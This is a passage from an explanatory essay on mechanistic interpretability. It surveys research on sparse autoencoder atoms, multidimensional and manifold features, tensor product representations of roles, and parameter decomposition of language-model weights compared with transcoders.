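Richness is a demanding condition because every possible combination of features has to occur, and with 131,072 features and K = 128 there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations. When K is 2 or more, no real language model can satisfy the condition exactly, because a model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, and finitely many activation vectors always fit on finitely many lines. The theorem therefore describes an idealised network. It also leaves open whether there are other exact dictionaries that are larger than the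 atomic one and use at least K entries at a time.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the network has atoms, and they reproduce activations only approximately. According to Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle*, such an SAE will still learn the atoms most common in its training data if the number of active latents is suitably limited, and a larger SAE will learn more atoms.

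One explanation of the idea uses an imaginary vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, that person would have to invent "nosidewalk" and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is two words instead of one. The vocabulary would also be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk". There is therefore pressure to keep the ordinary words, even in a small vocabulary.

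The formal version, Theorem 2, guarantees that an SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms. If C were 2 and T(m) were 0.01, the SAE would recover every atom active on at least 2% of inputs. The theorem assumes that no atom always occurs together with another, that exactly K atoms are active on each input, and that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

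The constant C doesn't depend on the size of the SAE or the number of atoms, but the formulas in the proof put it above 10³⁰⁰⁰ for K = 32, the smallest limit on active latents in the experiments. Since no atom can be active on more than 100% of inputs, the guarantee applies only when the omitted atoms practically never occur. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound seems loose. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered far more than the theorem guarantees, so the simulations are better evidence than the theorem that the principle works in practice.

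Many features form hierarchies, which break the assumption that no atom always occurs with another. A text about dogs is always about pets, for instance, if "pet" is the parent feature of "dog" and "cat". Theorem 3 extends the principle to such families. It also offers an explanation of feature splitting, which depends on how many latents the SAE can devote to the family:

- With one latent, the SAE learns a mixture that is active for all pets.
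- With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat". No latent is active for pets in general, so the broad feature seems to have split.
- With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, and the broad feature returns.

The third latent is useful only if the features' strengths vary independently. If "pet" and "dog" always have equal strength, a single latent for their sum reproduces them perfectly with one active entry instead of two. If the strength of "dog" relative to "pet" varies, one fixed direction can't reproduce every case. Theorem 3 assumes this kind of variation, but real parent and child features may not have it.

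### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory:

- Many latents in a small SAE will also appear in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different data will share many latents.
- Large enough SAEs will contain both parent and child features.

They tested these on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. These SAEs keep only the k most active latents for each text, instead of using a sparsity penalty. The value of k rose from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

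To compare two SAEs, the researchers measured the *cosine similarity* of their latents' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two latents, one from each SAE, could match if their similarity was at least 0.7. The researchers then found the largest set of such pairs in which no latent appeared twice. They called a latent *persistent* if it had a match in every larger SAE.

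In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents were persistent. When Peng and colleagues compared latents by when they were active instead of by their direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. In the medium and larger SAEs, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

The threshold of 0.7 can count a mixture of two features as a match for one of them. If the "pet" and "dog" directions are at right angles, an equal mixture of the two has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would match a pure "pet" latent. This matters because the theory is meant to distinguish mixtures from atoms.

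Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from different random starting values, or *seeds*:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in the SAE of the same size with another seed | Persistent, original seed | Persistent, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

The share of persistent latents barely depends on the seed, and the number that match across seeds rises from 470 in the smallest SAE to 17,856 in the largest. But almost half of the latents in the largest SAE have no match when only the seed changes. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only the most common atoms, but it means that nobody can treat a whole dictionary of this size as a list of atoms. The table also shows that the headline figure of about 70% comes from a favourable dictionary size.

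To test the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections, though eight of the ten pairs shared some data. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%. PCA is an easy baseline to beat because its directions must be at right angles to each other and small changes in the data can rotate many of them. A method that groups similar texts into clusters would be a harder test.

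For the third prediction, they used categories with known hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They looked for the single latent that best identified each category and tested it on new examples. On average, these latents were most accurate in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, at every level of the hierarchies. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and then returned. The table shows what share of words with certain beginnings the best Gemini latent for "starts with a" detected:

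| Latents in the SAE | Words starting with "ab" | Words starting with "ap" | Words starting with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

This result is surprising because most researchers expected larger SAEs to produce ever narrower latents. But size may not be the main cause, because the largest SAEs could also use four times as many latents per text as the SAE with 2,048 latents. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

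Peng and colleagues apply the same explanation to some polysemantic latents. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responds to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the largest SAE, separate latents cover these meanings. Templeton and colleagues had found that latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz, have directions similar to that of the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Peng and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty used in that work was too strong, so that each of these latents mixes a specific place with a shared feature for the area, and that allowing more latents to be active at once would separate the two.

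### Whether the atoms are real

The mathematics can't establish that atoms exist, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Theorem 1 shows that the features are unique if the linear representation hypothesis is true, so someone who finds unique features implausible can reject the hypothesis. The case for atoms therefore depends on the experiments.

The experiments support the theory because their results could have contradicted it. If latents had become strictly narrower as SAEs grew, few would have persisted. But the theory doesn't predict how many should persist, so a figure much lower than 70% could also have counted as "many". In simulated data built from atoms, an average of 94% to 96% of latents persisted when measured by activity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The lower figures for real models could mean that k was badly chosen, or that the postulate is only partly true of them.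 Stable latents could also reflect patterns in the texts rather than in the model, so comparisons with randomly initialised networks matter.

Embeddings are also a favourable place to look for atoms, because an embedding summarises a whole text, and a short list of topics is a natural way to describe a text. A language model's residual stream also has to carry intermediate results for later layers, such as Smith's loop counter. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone does, their results don't show that the layers studied by Templeton and colleagues have atoms.

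Finally, a direction can match across many SAEs without playing any role in the network's computation, because the SAEs learn only to reconstruct activation vectors and the matching rule only compares SAEs with one another. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry in 2023, and avoided some more powerful methods partly because these might recover features that the model itself can't access. Ablation could show whether the network uses a feature, but there is little opportunity to ablate features in embeddings, since they are the model's final output.

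Hierarchies make such experiments harder to interpret. Suppose "pet" and "dog" both have strength 1 in a text. One dictionary represents the text as 1 × pet + 1 × dog. Another replaces the "dog" direction with "dog minus half of pet" and represents the same text as 1.5 × pet + 1 × (dog − 0.5 × pet). The two sums are equal, and the corresponding latents are active on the same texts, so the dictionaries are equivalent under the theory. But removing the "dog" latent leaves 1 × pet in the first and 1.5 × pet in the second, so an ablation experiment could give different results depending on which dictionary the SAE learned.

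## The view that the smallest units are subspaces, curves or structured combinations

The two dictionaries for "pet" and "dog" use different directions, but both pairs span the same plane. One response is that the plane itself is the unit, and no pair of directions in it is special. Several groups of researchers who make claims of this kind accept that networks contain real, interpretable parts. But they argue that some of these parts have several dimensions or an internal structure, and that splitting them into single directions destroys what they represent.

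### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the most exact version of the claim. They define a feature as a function that assigns a point with one or more coordinates to each input on which it is active. Anyone can build a two-dimensional feature by listing two unrelated properties side by side, so they need a test of whether the coordinates belong together. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

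- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift achieves this.

The main example is the days of the week. Number them from Sunday = 0 to Saturday = 6, and place day k on a circle:

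f(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Moving forward two days means rotating by about 103 degrees. Friday is at 257 degrees, so the rotation takes it to 360 degrees, which is Sunday. The same rotation works from any starting day. Since rotation is a linear operation, a network can perform it with one weight matrix.

If the days are numbered from 0 (Sunday) to 6 (Saturday) along a single direction, Friday + 2 gives 7, which is not a day. Spacing the days differently doesn't help if moving forward one day replaces a day's position x with αx + β. Seven such steps must bring every day back to where it started, which is possible only if α = 1 and β = 0, and that leaves every day where it is. A network could still use one direction if a non-linear step subtracted 7 from results above 6. It could also give each day its own direction and add days by permuting the seven directions. Placing the days on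 a circle needs only two dimensions and no non-linear step.

A full circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are dependent under any rotation of the axes, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. No straight line contains more than two points of the circle, so no substantial part of it fits in fewer dimensions. Seven exact points on a circle are a borderline case, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility by calculating how much information the coordinates share under the rotation that minimises it, and how many points fit into a narrow band around a line.

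### Testing the circle of weekdays

To find such features, Engels and colleagues clustered SAE latents with similar directions. In GPT-2, the clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century formed circles, and all three ranked among the 28 most irreducible of 1,000 clusters.

A network can contain a circular representation without using it to calculate. GPT-2, for example, answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral 7B answered 125 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 143.

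The researchers then intervened on these two larger models. They located the plane containing the circle at the position of the word for the day, and moved the activation to the point for a different day. They set everything outside the plane to its average so that other copies of the information could not interfere. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

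In layer 8 of Mistral, the original answer's *logit* (a score the model converts into a probability) ended up 2.58 below that of the answer for the substituted day. With the plane the researchers had found by clustering SAE latents, the gap was 2.01. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended on the angle.

These results are good evidence that the plane is sufficient to represent the day. The dependence on angle suggests that both dimensions matter, since neither coordinate determines the angle by itself. It is less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable ones, and don't know whether they are rare or their method misses them.

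### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a plain number, such as a character count, may need several dimensions. The paper examines how the commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line and compare it with the width.

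When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Yet a single direction predicts the count well enough to account for 98.5% of its variation, so accurate prediction from one direction doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

They give two reasons for the extra dimensions. First, distinguishing 150 positions on a line requires either very long vectors or very small gaps, whereas a curve can keep neighbours apart at similar lengths. Second, an attention head has to compare the count with the line width, and it compares two vectors through their product. The product of two plain numbers grows as either number grows. With curves, the head can rotate one so that the product peaks when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the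 line is nearly full.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly changed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within this subspace changed whether the model broke the line.

### How SAEs represent curved surfaces

In the same study, ten latents covered the counting curve. Each was active over a range of counts, and two or three were active at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask whether SAEs usually represent such shapes this way. A *manifold* here is a smooth curve or surface, such as the circle of weekdays. An SAE can represent one globally, with a few latents that together span the space containing it, or locally, with many latents that each cover a patch. Bhalla and colleagues divide the local option into two:

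| Type | Latents for the whole surface | Active latents at each point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture (global) | About as many as the dimensions of the space that contains it | The same group everywhere |
| Shattering (local) | Many | One or a few, which differ from patch to patch |
| Dilution (local) | Many | Overlapping, redundant groups that change along the surface |

They prove that an idealised encoder achieves capture if the dictionary contains a group of latents that spans the right space and no two latents in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, all cosine similarities must be below 1/3. The proof allows latents to have negative values, but ordinary SAEs do not. Two non-negative latents can reach only the wedge between their directions, so a full circle around zero would need a third latent or a constant offset.

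The researchers first tested SAEs on artificial data, in which each point was the sum of positions on four of 48 known shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four latents at a time. The shapes shattered when the SAEs could use fewer latents and became diluted when they could use more.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Most used 64 to 256 latents at a time. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. The surfaces came from prompts that varied one concept, such as temperature, age, colour or year.

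On average, the SAEs did not achieve capture. As the researchers used more latents to reconstruct a surface, accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the surface needed, which Bhalla and colleagues classify as dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that were active every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. The main result is an average over surfaces and types of SAE, so it could hide individual cases of capture.

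This complicates the advice from Peng and colleagues, who blamed feature splitting on allowing too few active latents. Allowing more may help an SAE find a unit that is a single direction, but the artificial data suggest that it can also break a curve into more redundant pieces.

The shapes alone are weak evidence that the surfaces are units, since any set of activations that changes smoothly with a prompt will trace some curve. Stronger evidence comes from moving activations along the surfaces, which changed the model's output smoothly, for example from one weekday to the next.

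### Words and their roles

A single direction or curve does not explain how a network represents who did what to whom. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) drew attention to the question of how feature vectors combine to represent structured data. If a network simply added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

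McCoy, Soulos and colleagues propose an answer in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They describe a sentence as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each paired with a *role*, such as subject or object. Their formula for the network's vector is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a grid. The formula adds up the grids, and W and b turn the sum into a vector of the right size. Cognitive scientists call the sum of grids a *tensor product representation*.

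The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out of a small example. Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). In each grid, the rows stand for cats and dogs, and the columns stand for subject and object.

| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | First row of the summed grid | Second row of the summed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
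| Dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

To test whether a network's vectors have this form, the researchers use a substitution test called DISCOVER:

1. They choose the fillers and roles they think the network represents.
2. They train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. They put the formula's output in place of the network's vectors, run the rest of the network, and count how often the final answer is right.

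They started with four types of small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each role combined a letter's position from the left and from the right, average accuracy after substitution was at least 97.3% for every type of network and task. When all letters had the same role, the substitution worked poorly. A scheme with 729 roles also did worse than the successful one, which had 21, so a large number of adjustable values doesn't explain the success.

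McCoy and colleagues studied seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters, focusing on the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from this vector. For simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, the reconstruction was still perfect when they replaced the vector with the formula's output. This shows that the vectors contain the structure, but not that the language models use it.

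A harder test ran one of the seven models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three kinds of grammatical transformation. The researchers replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input in every layer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's accuracy.

They also edited single pairs. To make "polite" describe the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" describing the object and added its vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Replacing a word usually worked almost as well when they edited only that word's position, but changing a role worked much less well unless they also edited other positions,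 which suggests that information about structure is spread across the text.

### One direction for every pair

A defender of single directions could say that the network has one direction for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". In the formula, each pair of word and role does correspond to a fixed direction, W(f ⊗ r). But 10,000 words in 20 roles would need 200,000 directions, while the formula needs 10,020 filler and role vectors, plus W and b. McCoy and colleagues think a network is unlikely to have that many separate concepts. Their argument isn't decisive, because Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that a layer can store a very large number of features.

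The better evidence comes from pairs that the researchers withheld when they fitted the formula. For the letter networks, for example, they left out every list with C in third place. If the network stored each pair separately, the vectors for the other pairs would not help predict the vector for C in third place. Placing the leftover letters at random would then be the best strategy, and it would succeed once in n! attempts for n unfamiliar pairs, or one in six when n is 3.

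When several pairs were unfamiliar, the formula did much better than this for all the networks except the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic. In most of the cases tested, a pair's direction is built in a regular way from a word and a role that also appear in other pairs, so it is not the smallest unit.

The tests cover narrow sets of prompts, and the researchers supplied the roles themselves. The formula also includes all the major schemes for binding fillers to roles in vectors as special cases, so a successful substitution doesn't identify which scheme the network uses.

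### Regions where the network is linear

Another proposal is to look for units in the way non-linear functions divide the space of activations. For example, the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and has a slope of 2 above 1, so it is linear within each of three regions. In a larger network of ReLU neurons, each possible pattern of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a region with flat sides, called a polytope. Within a polytope, the network multiplies its input by one matrix and adds a constant vector.

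In 2022 Black and colleagues proposed interpreting networks through these polytopes. According to Engels and colleagues, Black's group regards areas with few polytopes as places where a linear representation could be valid. The weights determine the regions exactly, so finding them doesn't require training an SAE. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Bhalla and colleagues note that trained networks have far fewer regions than this maximum, but a researcher would still have to group them to get an explanation short enough to read. Most language models also have no exact regions of this kind, because they use attention and smooth activation functions.

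### The reply from defenders of single directions

Olah replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that features add together and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. He considers linearity much more important, because most interpretability methods can adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but if features don't behave linearly, the field has to rethink basic questions such as what weights mean. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace.

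On this view, a circle is a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. The ray from zero through the point for Tuesday always means "Tuesday", so a researcher can still use a direction to detect or steer that concept. For the whole week, the researcher can treat a group of latents as one unit. Gurnee and colleagues describe the counting curve both as ten latents and as a single curve. They first noticed the mechanism through the latents, but found that describing a model as many small pieces imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

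Under this reply, directions are still tools, but they are not always the smallest units. Olah acknowledges that no ray on such a surface is privileged, and that counting each ray as a feature would give infinitely many features. A list of latents is then only one of many ways to divide the surface. Olah suggests that speaking of one multidimensional feature would be more natural if, for instance, the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

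An SAE also doesn't indicate which latents belong together, so researchers need a method for grouping them. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried this on latents for colours, days and temperature, it failed to separate the three concepts. Measures of which latents are active together worked better, although the comparison used only three latents per concept.

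Even a correctly identified group of latents may not be minimal. If several latents redundantly cover each patch of a curve, removing one may change little, so the subspace containing the curve is a better candidate for the unit than the group. For words and roles, a group containing every known "as subject" latent would still lack the rule that predicts the vector for a new word in that role.

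## The view that the units lie in the weights

Directions, curves and pairs of words and roles all describe a network's activations. Some researchers think activations are the wrong place to look for units, because they show what a network represents but not how it computes. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose staff developed the main method in this section, objects in its *Paper Summary* that SAEs decode the inputs and outputs of a model's computations and not the model itself. The weights carry out the computation, so on this view the units should be parts of the weights.

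### Three accounts of one calculation

A small network trained on *modular addition* shows the difference between representing and computing. It adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Like the models that place weekdays on a circle, the network turns each number into an angle and represents it by the angle's sine and cosine. If the two angles are α and β, the answer depends on α + β, and

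cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The network therefore has to multiply, but its neurons can only add up weighted inputs and apply a ReLU. Researchers have given three accounts of how the neurons manage it:

1. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) treated the neurons as a black box. The researchers checked every possible pair of numbers and found that multiplication described the result well, but they didn't explain how the neurons multiply.
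2. One of the researchers later guessed that the neurons use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A sum of several ReLUs is a line with several bends, which can approximate a square.
3. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) found that the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one slice of the area under a curve.

In a simplified version of the third account, each neuron has its own phase φ and computes ReLU(cos((α + β)/2 + φ)). Its weight for a possible answer with angle γ is cos(γ + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates

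∫ ReLU(cos((α + β)/2 + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(α + β − γ)

where φ runs from 0 to 2π. The result is largest when γ equals α + β, so the right answer gets the highest score.

The sines and cosines were the same in all three accounts, so even a perfect list of the network's features would not have been enough to tell which account was right.

Conversely, networks that compute the same function can represent things differently. For instance, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles its activity but leaves the network's output unchanged. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that a broad class of such changes amounts to adding, duplicating and scaling features. The more spare parameters a network has, the more its representations can vary without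 changing what it computes.

### Four requirements for the parts

*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into parts. Braun and colleagues developed the first version at Apollo Research and introduced it in 2025. According to Apollo, the method largely recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the current version, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), to a small language model.

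A network's weights form one long list of numbers, and there are countless ways to write such a list as a sum of other lists. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a sum that meets four requirements:

- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Any set of parts that includes the needed ones is enough to reproduce the output.
- Each part is simple.

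If the method did not require parts to be simple, the whole network could count as a single part, as Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, points out in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

The requirement that few parts be needed at a time reflects how much unrelated knowledge a language model contains. A model uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France for only some texts, and removing that knowledge should not change its output on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues call this requirement "minimality", but it limits the number of parts in use and does not require each part to be indivisible.

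Under the requirement about sets of parts, two parts can both count as needed even if removing them together changes nothing. Suppose one adds 3 to an output and the other subtracts 3. Their effects cancel, but removing only one shifts the output by 3.

This requirement also rules out a decomposition with a separate part for each text in the training data, built to give the right output on that text and marked as unneeded on all others. A final part, never needed, would make up the difference between the sum of the other parts and the real weights. The result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. It fails the requirement because switching on the parts for other texts would ruin the output.

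### How VPD works

VPD treats each weight matrix as a sum of *rank-one* pieces. Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. It takes the dot product of v and the activation vector x, then adds that multiple of u to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the pieces can match features in superposition. Whatever the pieces fail to reproduce goes into a leftover matrix, which VPD always treats as unneeded.

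A second network, trained together with the pieces, estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token. This estimate is the piece's *causal importance* g, which runs from 0 (the model can do without the piece) to 1 (it can't). Training then tests the estimates by multiplying each piece by a number called a *mask*:

m = g + (1 − g) r

Here r is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays fully on, because its mask is 1 whatever r is. A piece with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1, so it may be off, partly on or fully on. The model's output should stay the same for every choice of r.

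Nobody can check every choice of r, so VPD samples them in two ways. For *random masks*, it draws each r at random. For *adversarial masks*, an optimiser adjusts the values of r step by step to change the output as much as possible. The adversarial masks are needed because a combination that does great damage may be too rare to turn up by chance.

The training loss has five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Requirement it serves |
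|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Any set with the needed pieces is enough |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under adversarial masks | Any set with the needed pieces is enough |
| Importance | High importance values | Few pieces are needed at a time |
| Frequency | Pieces that are needed on many tokens | Each piece is simple |
| Leftover | The size of the leftover matrix | The pieces add up to the weights |

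The frequency term is included because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs. Suppose a piece is needed on 8 tokens in a batch, 4 for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the importance penalty at 8, so that penalty does not favour the split. The frequency penalty for a piece needed on s tokens is s log₂(1 + s). This is about 25.4 for the single piece and about 18.6 for the two halves together, so training favours the split.

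### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and neuron blocks, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. VPD started with 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 of them stayed in use. On average, the model needed about 205 pieces per token, or 2.1% of those in use.

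The table shows how well the model predicts text when the pieces replace its weights, without the leftover matrices. A lower loss is better. "Compute recovered" is the share of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
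| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, which means the model typically gives the right token about a fifth less probability. The model does better with random masks, which leave the supposedly unneeded pieces partly on, so those pieces must still contribute something.

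The figure of 205 pieces also excludes the network that selects them. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. Researchers can inspect the pieces, but no one has explained how this second network selects them for each token.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative for studying computation is the *transcoder*. It works like an SAE but takes the input of a neuron block and predicts the block's output. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each latent can also contribute to the output of later blocks. A transcoder replaces the block with a wider network of a different form, so it may compute the same output in a different way. Every combination of VPD pieces, by contrast, is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

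Bushnaq and colleagues tested each kind of decomposition by replacing all four neuron blocks with it at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder, under three ways of counting parts. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders only to reproduce each layer's activations, so the test favoured VPD.

VPD's general advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. One set, trained and tested on the original model's clean activations, increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. In a second test, each transcoder received activations that contained the errors of the transcoders before it. Transcoders trained on clean inputs then increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Those trained with the errors increased it by 1.6 to 2.2 when tested on clean inputs. VPD's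 increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test.

This is a good argument for VPD as an account of mechanisms, though not as a way to get the lowest loss. A transcoder that works only when it receives particular errors has learned to compensate for them, which the original neuron block never had to do.

VPD also seems to avoid the analogue of feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the measure they used for this test, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. The requirement about sets of parts explains VPD's result, because if VPD split one mechanism into many overlapping pieces, each for a different context, random masks would switch on several at once and make the output too large.

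They also checked for splitting by comparing directions. In the smaller per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger ones, compared with 2.7% of pieces for VPD. This is weaker evidence because pieces from different VPD runs tend not to match well.

### Computations that span attention heads

Attention heads are natural units if each one has a separate function. VPD can test this because it divides a layer's weight matrices into pieces, and these matrices cover all of the layer's heads. Two of the matrices determine where the heads attend. For each position, the *query* matrix computes a query, which represents the information relevant to that position, and the *key* matrix computes a key, which represents the information available there. A head gives more weight to an earlier position when its key matches the current position's query.

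The model's second layer has six heads, one of which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would usually call it the "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that together produce attention to recent tokens, and both have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

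The pair is therefore a better candidate than any single head for the unit behind this behaviour. The same head also takes part in other behaviours, such as attending to earlier punctuation, so it isn't the smallest unit either.

Another query piece in this layer responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It combines with a key piece for the word "it" to detect phrases such as "it is". The pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

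### Six pieces or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. First, they searched for the smallest set that predicts "her" when everything else is off. They found six pieces, which form two pathways:

- One carries information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", through attention in the last layer.
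- The other recognises "lost" as a verb and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely.

The probability of "her" rises to 0.895 when only these six pieces are on. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost". This would be an excellent result by the usual standards of circuit research.

But the six pieces fail the stricter test. When an adversary chooses which of the remaining pieces to switch on, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. A second search, which used random and adversarial masks, produced a set of 150 pieces for which the probability under adversarial masks was 0.443. Many of the extra pieces may be needed to suppress predictions of other words.

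A circuit that is sufficient by itself can therefore leave out most of what the model does to reach its answer. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching off everything else. Their alternative is harder to understand, though, and they don't try to explain all 150 pieces.

They also edited the model by hand. They took a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its writing direction to that of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional fine-tuning method did better, with fewer side effects, when trained on 947 examples. The researchers chose this task because the model had pieces that were used almost only for emoticons. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a case study from a hackathon, another researcher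 used the same decomposition for fine-tuning. Results improved when the researcher trained only the one piece whose description mentioned German and nothing else.

### Limits of the method

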